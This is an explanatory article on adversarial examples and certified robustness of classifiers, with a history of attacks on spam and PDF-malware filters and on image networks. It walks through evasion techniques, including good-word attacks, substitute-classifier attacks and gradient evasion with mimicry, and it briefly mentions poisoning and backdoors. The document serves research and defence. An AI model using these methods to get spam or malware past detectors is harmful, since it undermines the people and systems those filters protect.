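# Adversarial examples and the certification of classifier robustness

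## What a small perturbation is, and what a certificate claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer, even though the right answer stays the same. The best-known cases are photographs that look identical to a person but get different labels from an image classifier. The same is possible with sound recordings. Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that such changes take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance, so ordinary testing with noisy inputs tends to miss them.

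Neural networks help steer cars and read medical scans, and the people who rely on them want guarantees. One such guarantee is a robustness certificate, a mathematical proof that no change to one particular input, within stated limits, can alter the classifier's output. How useful the proof is depends on those limits.

### Scores, margins and the decision boundary

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. It usually computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. An input lies on the decision boundary when two classes tie for the highest score, and crossing the boundary changes the label.

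An invented picture of three pixels is enough to show this in numbers. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the picture is x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.9). There are two classes, A and B, with these scores:

- score of A = 2x₁ + 2x₃
- score of B = x₂ + 2.3

For this picture A scores 2.8 and B scores 2.5. The label is A and the margin is 0.3.

A large margin does not by itself mean that the boundary is far away. Multiplying both scores by 100 raises the margin to 30 without changing any picture's label. Brau and colleagues show the same thing on a real photograph. A standard image network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with limited sensitivity had a certificate out to about 0.24. This is a single image, but the arithmetic behind it is general. Converting a margin into a distance requires the Lipschitz constant, which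 is the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. In the toy classifier, the margin can change by at most 3 per unit of straight-line distance, because the vector of pixel weights, (2, −1, 2), has length 3.

### Measuring a change

The change added to an input is the perturbation, and its size depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. Two norms dominate the subject. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change: square each entry, add, take the root. For the perturbation (0.03, −0.04, 0) the ℓ∞ norm is 0.04 and the ℓ2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The two can disagree about which of two changes is the larger, as the last two rows here do:

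| Perturbation | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (0.03, −0.04, 0) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| (0, 0, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) | 0.04 | 0.069 |

The disagreement grows with more pixels. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each number by 8/255, about 0.031, gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of 0.031 × √3072, or roughly 1.74. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a network that provably keeps the right label on 70.6% of CIFAR-10 test images under any change of ℓ2 length up to 36/255, about 0.14. The same network was right on 21.0% under attack with ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. This ℓ∞ limit allows changes up to about twelve times as long as the ℓ2 limit does, even though 8/255 is the smaller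 number.

The perturbation set contains every change that an attacker is assumed able to make. Usually, it is every perturbation whose norm is at most a radius ε. For the three-pixel picture, the ℓ∞ set is a cube around x and the ℓ2 set is a ball. Some branches of the field have settled on one norm. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats only ℓ∞ and describes this as standard for networks trained for certification.

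The perturbation set is part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities. An evasion attack changes the inputs to a trained classifier without interfering with its training. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, notes that the field mainly assumes evasion attackers who know everything about the network, including its parameters. A proof that covers every perturbation in the set also holds against attackers who know less.

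### "For every perturbation in the set"

Broadly, an adversarial example is any input made so that the classifier's label differs from the true one. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the true label as the one given by a "labeling oracle", in practice a group of people. Nobody can write a formula for that oracle, so researchers usually use a narrower definition. They start from an input that the classifier labels correctly, look for a perturbation within radius ε that changes the classifier's output, and assume that such a small change doesn't alter the true label.

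A certificate makes the opposite claim about the classifier's output. In symbols, with f for the classifier and δ for the perturbation:

for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x + δ) = f(x).

Within an ℓ∞ radius of ε, the toy classifier's margin falls most when the first and third pixels are darkened by ε and the second is brightened by ε. This lowers the margin by 2ε + ε + 2ε = 5ε. At ε = 0.05 the margin falls by at most 0.25, from 0.3 to 0.05, so the label stays A. This proof covers all of the infinitely many pictures within that radius without testing any of them.

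At ε = 0.07, the same move lowers the margin by 0.35 and the label flips to B. Of the eight ways to push every pixel up or down by the full 0.07, only this one changes the label; the next most damaging lowers the margin by 0.21. A tester who tried only the other seven would have missed the failure. Images in MNIST, the usual collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so each has 2 to the power 784 such combinations.

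For a linear classifier like this one, a formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives it for ℓ2 as the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, here 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. For ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the distance is 0.3 / 5 = 0.06. Deep networks have no such formula, so their certificates rely on bounds.

### Verification and certification

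Brau and colleagues distinguish verification from certification by whether the radius is given in advance. Their verifier takes a classifier, an input and a radius ε, and returns either a proof that the input is safe at ε or "unknown". Certification starts without a radius and seeks how large a radius can be proved safe around the input. Their certificate is a radius above zero within which the label cannot change.

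*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) instead defines a certificate as a yes-or-no decision at a preset radius, because anyone who receives a radius ends up comparing it with a preset one. The choice of definition matters little, since either kind of answer can be used to find the other. As Brau and colleagues observe, a verifier that settles every case can locate the largest safe radius by repeated halving. For the three-pixel picture, a search that starts with the interval from 0 to 0.1 would test 0.05 (safe), 0.075 (unsafe), 0.0625 (unsafe) and 0.05625 (safe). These four tests narrow the interval containing the true value, 0.06, to a width of about 0.006.

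A sound verifier never certifies an input that some perturbation in the set can flip. A complete verifier also decides every case, so if it does not certify an input, an adversarial example exists. Complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary neural networks, and the known methods take time exponential in network size in the worst case. Most verifiers are therefore sound but leave some inputs undecided. In practice, rounding in the software can undermine soundness, so *Getting a-Round Guarantees* distinguishes the radius guaranteed in theory from the one the software computes.

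### Bounds from two sides

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) defines the robustness radius of a prediction as the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For the toy picture, the radius in ℓ∞ is 0.06. The proof at 0.05 gives a lower bound on this value, and the flip at 0.07 gives an upper bound. An attack searches for one harmful perturbation and can miss some that exist. An incomplete verifier errs in the other direction, because it keeps the calculation manageable by allowing for outputs that no real perturbation produces.

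The same holds for a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the set, and certified accuracy the share that it labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. Computing robust accuracy exactly is in general intractable, so, as *Stop Walking in Circles!* (2025) explains, researchers run an attack and report what survives. That figure is an upper bound, and a stronger attack lowers it. The order is always

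certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 94 of 100 test images. An attack flips 22 of those, and a verifier certifies 58 of the 72 that are left. The attack failed to flip the other 14 and the verifier failed to certify them, so true robust accuracy lies between 58% and 72%. If an exhaustive check, far too slow for routine use, found harmful perturbations for 5 of the 14, the true figure would be 67%. A better attack might lower the upper bound to 68% and a tighter verifier might raise the lower bound to 65%, but neither bound can cross 67%. An empirical defence has only an upper bound, because its strength is known only from the attacks tried against it.

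The undecided share can be large in practice. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) examined an MNIST network for which attacks showed that at most 48% of the images could be robustly classified. The more precise verifier certified 22% of the images when used alone. Running a less computationally demanding verifier first, and the more precise one only on the images still uncertified, raised the share to 36% for the same network. A low certified accuracy may therefore reflect a fragile classifier or a loose proof, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

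Lai and colleagues give both bounds for one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.1%. The attack column comes from AutoAttack, a widely used attack for testing robustness.

| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

The classifier's true robust accuracy is known to within about six percentage points at the smallest radius, but the uncertainty grows to more than 20 points at three times that radius.

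Certified accuracy can also drop steeply over a short range of radii. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed and tried to verify the same 100 test images on each, with a limit of five minutes per image. On average, the verifier certified 81.6 images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.006, 54.3 at 0.007 and 22.3 at 0.008. These averages are rough, because the standard deviation across networks ranged from 20 to 29 images. Each network had a clean accuracy of about 99.4%. A reader who saw only the result at 0.006 would judge the networks very differently from one who saw only the result at 0.008.

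### Stable, correct, and how far the right answer reaches

A certificate proves that an output is stable, but the output may still be wrong. Brau and colleagues write that if the classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In the invented test set, a verifier could issue certificates for some of the six images that the classifier mislabels, but those images would not count towards certified accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) call a classifier "robust" at an input if its label holds across the whole ball, and "astute" if that label is also correct.

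Even a label that is correct for the original input can be wrong elsewhere in the ball, because the true class may change there. A handwritten 3 can lean, thicken or fade and remain a 3, but two short strokes on the left, joining its open ends to the middle, make it an 8. The data variation bound is the limit a task sets on how far an input may change while its true label stays the same. For a single input, Tramèr and colleagues define the matching quantity as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its true class, and they show a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change.

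Whether such a change counts as small depends on the norm. New strokes that turn twenty pixels from black to white have an ℓ2 length of √20, about 4.5. Brightening 625 background pixels by 0.3 leaves the digit as legible as before, yet has a larger ℓ2 length, 7.5. The ℓ∞ norm reverses the order, with 0.3 for the brightening and 1 for the strokes.

Within-class spread (how much inputs of the same class differ) and class separation (the distance between inputs of different classes) both affect the data variation bound. Yang and colleagues measured separation in ℓ∞ and found that the closest pair of MNIST training images with different labels lay 0.737 apart, while the customary test radius is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the closest pair lay 0.212 apart, and the customary radius is 0.031. These distances are only upper limits on the data variation bound, because an image outside the dataset may lie closer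 and still belong to a different class.

A certificate with a radius far below the data variation bound leaves an attacker many harmless-looking changes to try. If the radius exceeds that bound, the classifier has to keep its label even where the label is no longer correct. Whether the proof matters for a given task therefore depends on how large the radius is and which norm measures it.

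## 2004 to 2013: attacks on spam and malware filters become a research field

Spam filters were among the first classifiers whose inputs came from people trying to defeat them. A filter trained on past mail works only as long as future mail looks similar, and spammers have an incentive to make it look different. *Adversarial Classification* (Domingos, 2004) described the same problem in fraud detection, intrusion detection and counter-terrorism. A classifier's performance could fall quickly after deployment as its opponents adapted, and the only remedy at the time was to rebuild it repeatedly by hand.

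### Good words and bad words

Many early text filters were linear. They gave each word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a message, and blocked the message if the total passed a threshold. Suppose a filter blocks anything above 1 and gives "pills" a weight of 2, "discount" 1.5, "meeting" −1.2, "agenda" −0.9 and "minutes" −0.8. An advertisement containing "discount" and "pills" scores 3.5. Adding the three office words below the sales pitch lowers the total to 0.6, so the advertisement gets through. If the spammer also misspells "pills" so that the filter doesn't recognise it, adding "meeting" alone lowers the total to 0.3.

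A word's weight in such a filter is the same whatever else the message contains, so a spammer who knows the weights can pick the best words to change from a list. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) explain that the first systematic attacks changed the words with the largest weights first, which kept the number of changes small and the message readable.

A good word attack adds words typical of legitimate email to a spam message. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), tested passive attackers, who guess which words will help, and active ones, who get feedback from the filter. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), random or common words failed against a naive Bayes filter, which estimates from past mail how strongly each word points to spam. Random dictionary words help little because most of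 them seldom appear in anyone's legitimate mail. Words that are frequent in legitimate mail and rare in spam are a better guess. Lowd and Meek found that a passive attacker could get half of the blocked spam past either of their two filters by adding 150 words or fewer. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), credit John Graham-Cumming with suggesting an active attack in 2004, in which a spammer trains a second filter on the responses of the first and uses it to find good words.

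Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated the contest as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have costs. They worked out the spammer's best alterations and rebuilt the filter in advance to catch messages altered in that way. Their spammer knew the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning* (2005), considered unrealistic. Lowd and Meek's own attacker has to learn about the classifier by querying it, and pays for each change:

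a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the message the spammer would ideally send, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ equals 1, the total is the ℓ1 norm of the perturbation, the sum of its absolute changes. The spammer wants the lowest-cost message that the filter lets through. Its cost is the distance from xᵃ to the decision boundary, which is the robustness radius measured in a different norm. A certificate gives a lower bound on this quantity, which was already defined in 2005 as the minimum cost of an attack.

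### A taxonomy of attacks

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, sorted attacks along three axes because a collection of tricks doesn't show designers which attacks they have overlooked. Their running example was a network intrusion detector. They also proposed defences that they called speculative, including randomising the decision boundary and feeding the attacker misleading data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) applied the scheme to spam in *The security of machine learning* and warned that changing an algorithm to withstand worst-case attacks will generally make it less effective on average.

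Huang and colleagues named the subject and defined it as "the study of effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". Their definition covers both designing algorithms that resist attack and studying what attackers can and can't do. They kept the three axes and added privacy to the second.

| Axis | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative: the attacker affects the training data | Emails stuffed with ordinary words teach a filter to block normal mail |
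| | Exploratory: training is left alone | A spammer adds good words to a message |
| Security violation | Integrity: harmful inputs get through | An intruder rearranges system calls so that a detector sees nothing unusual |
| | Availability: errors make the system unusable | A business gets a competitor's filter to block customers' orders |
| | Privacy: the attacker extracts confidential information | Someone queries a published classifier to learn about its training data |
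| Specificity | Targeted: one input or a few | The attacker wants a filter to block one particular email |
| | Indiscriminate: a broad class of inputs | Any spam that gets past the filter will do |

The three axes are independent, so each attack has a place on all of them. An attack that uses adversarial examples, in the sense used for images, is exploratory and usually against integrity, and it can be targeted or indiscriminate. A certificate addresses only this kind of attack, because it concerns a classifier whose training is over. If someone tampered with the training data, the certificate would still be a valid proof about the resulting classifier.

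Causative attacks can be subtle. Barreno and colleagues give the example of a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" The spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order can't tell the two apart. If it learns from the harmless message as an example of legitimate mail, it becomes more likely to let the sales pitch through.

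Huang and colleagues also describe a defence for the spam filter SpamBayes. The defender trains the filter with and without each new message and discards messages that noticeably increase errors. This caught every message in their "dictionary" attacks, which use emails filled with ordinary words. Correctly classified legitimate mail fell from 98% to 95%, while correctly classified spam rose from 80% to 87%.

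Their paper describes this as a game with a fixed order of moves. The defender first chooses a learning algorithm. The attacker, who may know this choice, then chooses how to corrupt the training data, the test data or both. The algorithm produces a classifier, whose errors on the test data decide the outcome. They advise designers to assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the algorithm, because a system that depends on a secret algorithm fails when the algorithm leaks.

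### What an attacker can change

How dangerous an attacker is depends on the application. Huang and colleagues show why by comparing SpamBayes with a detector that learned the usual pattern of traffic on Abilene, an American backbone network, and raised an alarm when traffic departed from it.

Some of the limits come from how people use the system. A person who trains a personal spam filter has no reason to mislabel mail on purpose. They are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate, but easier to trick into marking a strange-looking message as spam. Huang and colleagues therefore set aside attacks that needed spam to be labelled as legitimate, and studied attacks that make the filter block legitimate mail. The traffic detector trained on unlabelled data, so this obstacle didn't apply to it.

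An attacker's options also depend on the features. An email has a huge number of possible words, but the sender can only include each one or leave it out. The traffic detector had just 54 features, one for each link, and an attacker could change any of them a great deal, up to the link's capacity. Under the paper's assumptions, attackers could add traffic but not delay or remove other people's. Email senders face similar limits, since they control the text but not the routing, the exact arrival time or the information that mail servers add on the way.

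The distribution of words in email can help an attacker. Most words are rare, so a filter has little evidence about each of them, and a few malicious emails can shift their weights. Any single rare word will probably never appear in the victim's mail again, but several out of thousands probably will. This is why poisoning an entire dictionary works so well.

Huang and colleagues draw two models of an attacker's capability from these cases. In the insertion model, the attacker can create a limited number of inputs but can put anything in them, as a spammer does. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any of the existing inputs, but only to a limited degree. The traffic detector fits the alteration model because each of its data points covers a period when many other people are also using the network. An attacker who could see the traffic on one link added enough junk during training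 to raise average traffic by 10%, which increased the detector's miss rate for a later attack from 3.67% to 28%.

They presented these models when discussing training data, but the alteration model also applies easily to a single test input. If the input is an image and the norm of the alteration is at most ε, the model gives exactly the perturbation set of a certificate. Their treatment of evasion costs comes even closer, since it measures changes by ℓp distances, the family that includes ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

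The insertion model has no such counterpart. An attacker who can write any message doesn't start from a particular input, so there is no neighbourhood to certify. A certificate protects only against attackers who must start from a particular input, and whether attackers face that constraint depends on the application.

A plain norm also leaves out limits on what an attacker can change. An attacker who can only add traffic can only make the entries of the perturbation positive, whereas an ℓ∞ ball also allows decreases. A certificate for the whole ball would still hold against this attacker, but a classifier might fail to earn it because of changes the attacker could never make. Huang and colleagues also note that outsiders can usually alter only malicious inputs. For a malware filter facing such attackers, certificates for malicious files matter far more than certificates for harmless ones.

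Theorists at that time studied how many queries an attacker needs to evade a classifier. Huang and colleagues considered classifiers that split the inputs into two sets, at least one of them convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Linear classifiers belong to this family. For some measures of the change to the input, including ℓ1 distance, an attacker could evade the classifier with nearly the smallest possible change, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially and without reconstructing the whole boundary. For other ℓp distances, they showed that no efficient query method exists.

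They regarded such lower bounds on queries as significant evidence of security. But a lower bound shows only that finding a harmful input takes many queries, and an attacker who obtains the classifier's parameters doesn't need to query it. A certificate proves that no harmful input exists within its radius. The 2011 paper states that "no proven defense against evasion has thus far been proposed".

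For privacy, by contrast, the same paper could cite a formal guarantee. Differential privacy requires that changing one row of a database change the logarithm of any response's probability by at most a small amount. Like a certificate, it covers every change of a stated kind, including changes nobody has tried. Designers usually achieve it by adding random noise, which makes the answers less accurate.

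### Evasion as an optimisation problem

Earlier work on evasion dealt mainly with linear classifiers and others that assign one class to a convex region. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) introduced a method for attacking any classifier whose score has a gradient, including neural networks and many support vector machines. A support vector machine places its boundary, which may be straight or curved, as far as it can from the training examples.

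Their classifier computes a score g(x) and labels an input legitimate if the score is below zero and malicious otherwise. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

The distance d should reflect the effort of making changes, and d_max is the most that the attacker can change, so the allowed changes form a perturbation set with radius d_max. The attacker pushes the score as low as possible instead of stopping just below zero, because the defender could catch a sample just below zero by moving the threshold slightly.

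The gradient of g gives the rate at which the score changes with each input value. The attack uses it as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current input.
2. Take a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the score fastest.
3. If the new input is further than d_max from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
4. Repeat until further steps barely lower the score.

For the three-pixel picture from the previous section, let g be the margin of A over B. Its gradient is (2, −1, 2) everywhere. Two steps of ℓ2 length 0.05 lower the margin from 0.3 to 0.15 and then to 0. A third step would bring it to −0.15, but if d_max is 0.12, the attack must move the picture back to (0.42, 0.24, 0.82). The margin there is −0.06, so the label is B.

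With a curved boundary, the search can get stuck in a region where the score is flat and inputs are still classified as malicious, or wander to inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score is unreliable. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a "mimicry" term, weighted by λ, which rewards inputs that resemble known legitimate ones. The search then takes a less direct path and may need more changes, but it is less likely to get stuck.

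An attacker who doesn't know the classifier can still use the method. The attacker collects similar data, labels it with the target classifier, trains a substitute on those labels and runs the attack on the substitute.

Biggio and colleagues used handwritten digits to demonstrate the attack visually. They trained a linear support vector machine on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3. Each step changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels, where each pixel ranges from 0 to 255. The total change reached its limit of 5,000 grey levels after 500 steps. Without mimicry, the final image looked only faintly like a 7, but the classifier reliably labelled it as one. With mimicry (λ = 10), it looked like a mixture of the two digits.

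That limit is large enough to turn almost 20 pixels from black to white, and Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. The mimicry image may therefore no longer have a clear correct label. This doesn't matter much to a spammer, as long as the message gets through and sells something, but it matters a good deal for a certificate, because its radius should stay within the data variation bound.

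### The PDF experiment

The more realistic test used malware hidden in PDF files. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and split them evenly into training and test sets in five ways. Their classifiers counted how often each of about 100 structural keywords occurred in a file. Removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attacker could only increase the counts. They measured distance as the number of keywords added, up to 50. They set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake and measured how much malware it then missed.

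The linear classifiers failed almost every time after 5 to 10 keyword additions. Their gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack added the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually "/Linearized", until it reached the cap of 100, and would then move to the next one. Support vector machines with curved boundaries were harder to evade. Attackers with a substitute classifier trained on only 100 files did nearly as well as attackers who knew everything about the target.

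Neural networks at first seemed much more robust because the attack's search was weak. Their scores were almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. Adding the mimicry term let the search continue, and far more of the malware got past the same networks.

Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier mistaken the failure of a weak attack for evidence that a classifier was robust. Biggio and Roli recount that the two attacked their own PDF detector in 2013, and their most aggressive strategy succeeded on 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation and suggested that the detector's nonlinearity protected it, but their attack suited linear classifiers. When they later used the gradient method, they found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

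Biggio and colleagues suggested two remedies. Designers could draw the classifier's boundary tightly around the legitimate examples, so that malware would have to imitate them closely, which is difficult for a file that must still contain a working exploit. They could also add attack samples to the training set. The researchers expected that better security would probably mean more false alarms, and offered no proof that either remedy would stop a stronger attack.

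### When the field began

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial examples to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and mention that Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with plastic-like fakes even earlier. They also list a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and the AISec workshop series, which reached its tenth edition in 2017. Many papers instead date the field from 2014, when the finding by Szegedy and colleagues that imperceptible changes fool image networks began to attract wide attention. Biggio and Roli call this later date the primary misconception about the field, and argue that deep-learning researchers rediscovered much that was already known, including attacks through substitute classifiers.

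Both co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, so they have a stake in the question, and one of their priority claims is wrong in its details. They credit that paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST digits against nonlinear algorithms, but its digit experiment used a linear classifier. The nonlinear classifiers were in its experiments on PDF malware detection.

Biggio and Roli have the better case on when the field began, since by 2011 it had a name, a taxonomy and a theory of evasion costs. They acknowledge that the later work added something. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what image networks had learned, and expected that changing an image's label would require visible changes to the object or the background. The changes they found were almost invisible. Attacks on spam filters had not needed invisible changes, since a spam message can look odd and still work.

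By 2017, causative and exploratory attacks were better known as poisoning and evasion, according to Biggio and Roli, who kept integrity, availability and privacy as the attacker's goals. In their chart, they treat "adversarial examples" as another name for evasion and separate ordinary poisoning from backdoors, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in a network and later activates it with a chosen input.

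### Reactive and proactive security

Biggio and Roli use image spam to illustrate reactive security, in which each side responds to the other's last move. In 2005 spammers began putting their text in pictures, where text filters couldn't read it. Defenders responded with databases of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, much like the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, and defenders turned to classifiers based on visual features.

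In proactive security, this exchange takes place before the system is deployed. The designer writes down a threat model, simulates the attacks it allows, adds countermeasures where needed and repeats the process. Biggio and Roli recommend simulating attacks of increasing strength and plotting how accuracy falls as d_max grows. A classifier that is more accurate on untouched inputs may do worse under attack, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

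But they overclaim when they say such a curve ensures that accuracy won't drop by more than a given amount as long as the perturbation stays below a given size. The curve records only the attacks the designer ran, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy but can't guarantee a minimum.

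## 2013 to 2015: image networks flip, and the linear explanation

Biggio and colleagues limited how far an input could move, then lowered the classifier's score as much as possible within that limit. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues instead chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change to the image that would produce it. Their search gave a distance for each image, while the earlier attack gave a success rate at a fixed distance.

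### Searching for the smallest change

For an image x, a classifier f and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that would

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l,

with every pixel staying between 0 and 1. The label changes abruptly at the decision boundary, so an optimiser gets no hint of how close it is. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a loss that falls as the network becomes more confident in l:

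minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l).

The constant c sets the penalty for a longer change. They tried different values of c and solved the problem for each one with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method. This would find the shortest change that produces the chosen label if the loss were convex. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the lengths they report are upper bounds on the shortest possible.

They tested small networks on MNIST digits and two large ones on photographs. The large ones were AlexNet, which sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes, and QuocNet, which had about a billion parameters and had learned from some ten million YouTube images. The search found an adversarial example close to every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per colour value (the root mean square), less than two of the 255 steps between black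 and white. In the published examples, AlexNet labelled every altered photograph "ostrich".

The MNIST results allow a comparison between simple and deep classifiers. The last column gives the ℓ2 length of the change, which is the average change per pixel multiplied by √784 = 28.

| MNIST classifier | Test error | Change per pixel | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty on large weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
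| Linear, heavy penalty on large weights | 20% | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |

The lightly penalised linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the deep networks, so depth can't be the only cause. The heavy penalty made the change needed to fool the classifier five times as large, but nearly tripled the test error. That change, of length 8.4, is nearly twice as long as the 20-pixel change that can turn a 3 into a 5, so it may alter the digit itself rather than just fool the classifier.

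Random noise did far less damage. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The adversarial changes were about a sixteenth of that size and caused the targeted network to misclassify every image.

### Transfer between networks

Adversarial examples made for one network sometimes caused errors in another. Changes computed for the network with 200 units per layer made the network with 100 misclassify 20.3% of images, while larger noise caused no errors. Szegedy and colleagues also split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. The second network misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for the first, compared with 2.4% of images with noise of about the same size.

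These rates are modest, but stretching the same changes to 0.1 per pixel raised the second network's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. This suggests that a direction that causes errors in one network also causes them in another, although the decision boundary is a little further away in the second.

They proposed that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which they compared to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every point. In the same way, almost every test image could have an adversarial example next to it without one ever appearing in a test set. The analogy fits the observations, but it doesn't explain why networks trained on different images should have their pockets in the same places.

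### Layer-by-layer bounds

Szegedy and colleagues also bounded how much a network could amplify a small change to its input. They used each layer's Lipschitz constant, which is the most that layer can amplify a change. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, this is the matrix's largest singular value. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

For AlexNet, they calculated a Lipschitz bound of 2.75 for the first layer, between 7 and 11 for each of the next four, and between 3 and 4 for each of the last three. The product, about 790,000, bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Brau and colleagues give a rule for certification in which the margin is divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant, and no ℓ2 change shorter than the result can flip the label. With a margin of 10, AlexNet's certified radius would be about 0.000009. The changes that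 fooled it had an average ℓ2 length of about 2.5, so the upper bound on its robustness radius from attacks was hundreds of thousands of times the certified lower bound.

Much of that gap comes from multiplying the layer bounds. The product assumes that a single perturbation is stretched as much as possible in every layer, which rarely happens, and Brau and colleagues call the resulting estimate overly pessimistic. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that a large bound doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, but a small one guarantees that they don't. They proposed penalising the layer bounds during training. A certificate relies on the same kind of guarantee, but the bounds for AlexNet were too large to provide a useful one.

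### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed extreme nonlinearity. They started from the fact that most digital images store each colour value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier should therefore not change its answer when every value changes by less than that.

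A linear classifier may do so anyway, because it adds up its reactions to all the values. If w is its vector of weights and η the perturbation, then

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

If no entry of the perturbation η may exceed ε in size, the score rises most when each entry is +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score rises by εmn. The rise therefore grows with the number of inputs, while the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm stays at ε.

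A hypothetical linear classifier has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive score means class A, and a negative score means class B. An attacker takes an image that scores +0.5 and moves every input by 8/255 against the sign of its weight. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. The score falls to −0.46, and the classifier labels the image B.

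Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 8/255. Write sᵢ for the random sign, +1 or −1, of input i. The score then behaves as follows:

1. The score changes by ε(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_d s_d), where d is the number of inputs.
2. The average change is zero, because each sign is as likely to be positive as negative.
3. The variance is ε²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²), because the product of two independent signs averages zero and the cross terms disappear.
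4. If every weight has size m, the standard deviation is εm√d. Here that is 0.031 × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017.

The chosen perturbation changes the score by εmd and a typical random one changes it by εm√d, so the chosen one has √d times the effect, about 55 times here. Random signs would flip this label only if they changed the score by almost 29 standard deviations. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds sums of independent terms, the probability of that is below 10⁻¹⁷⁹.

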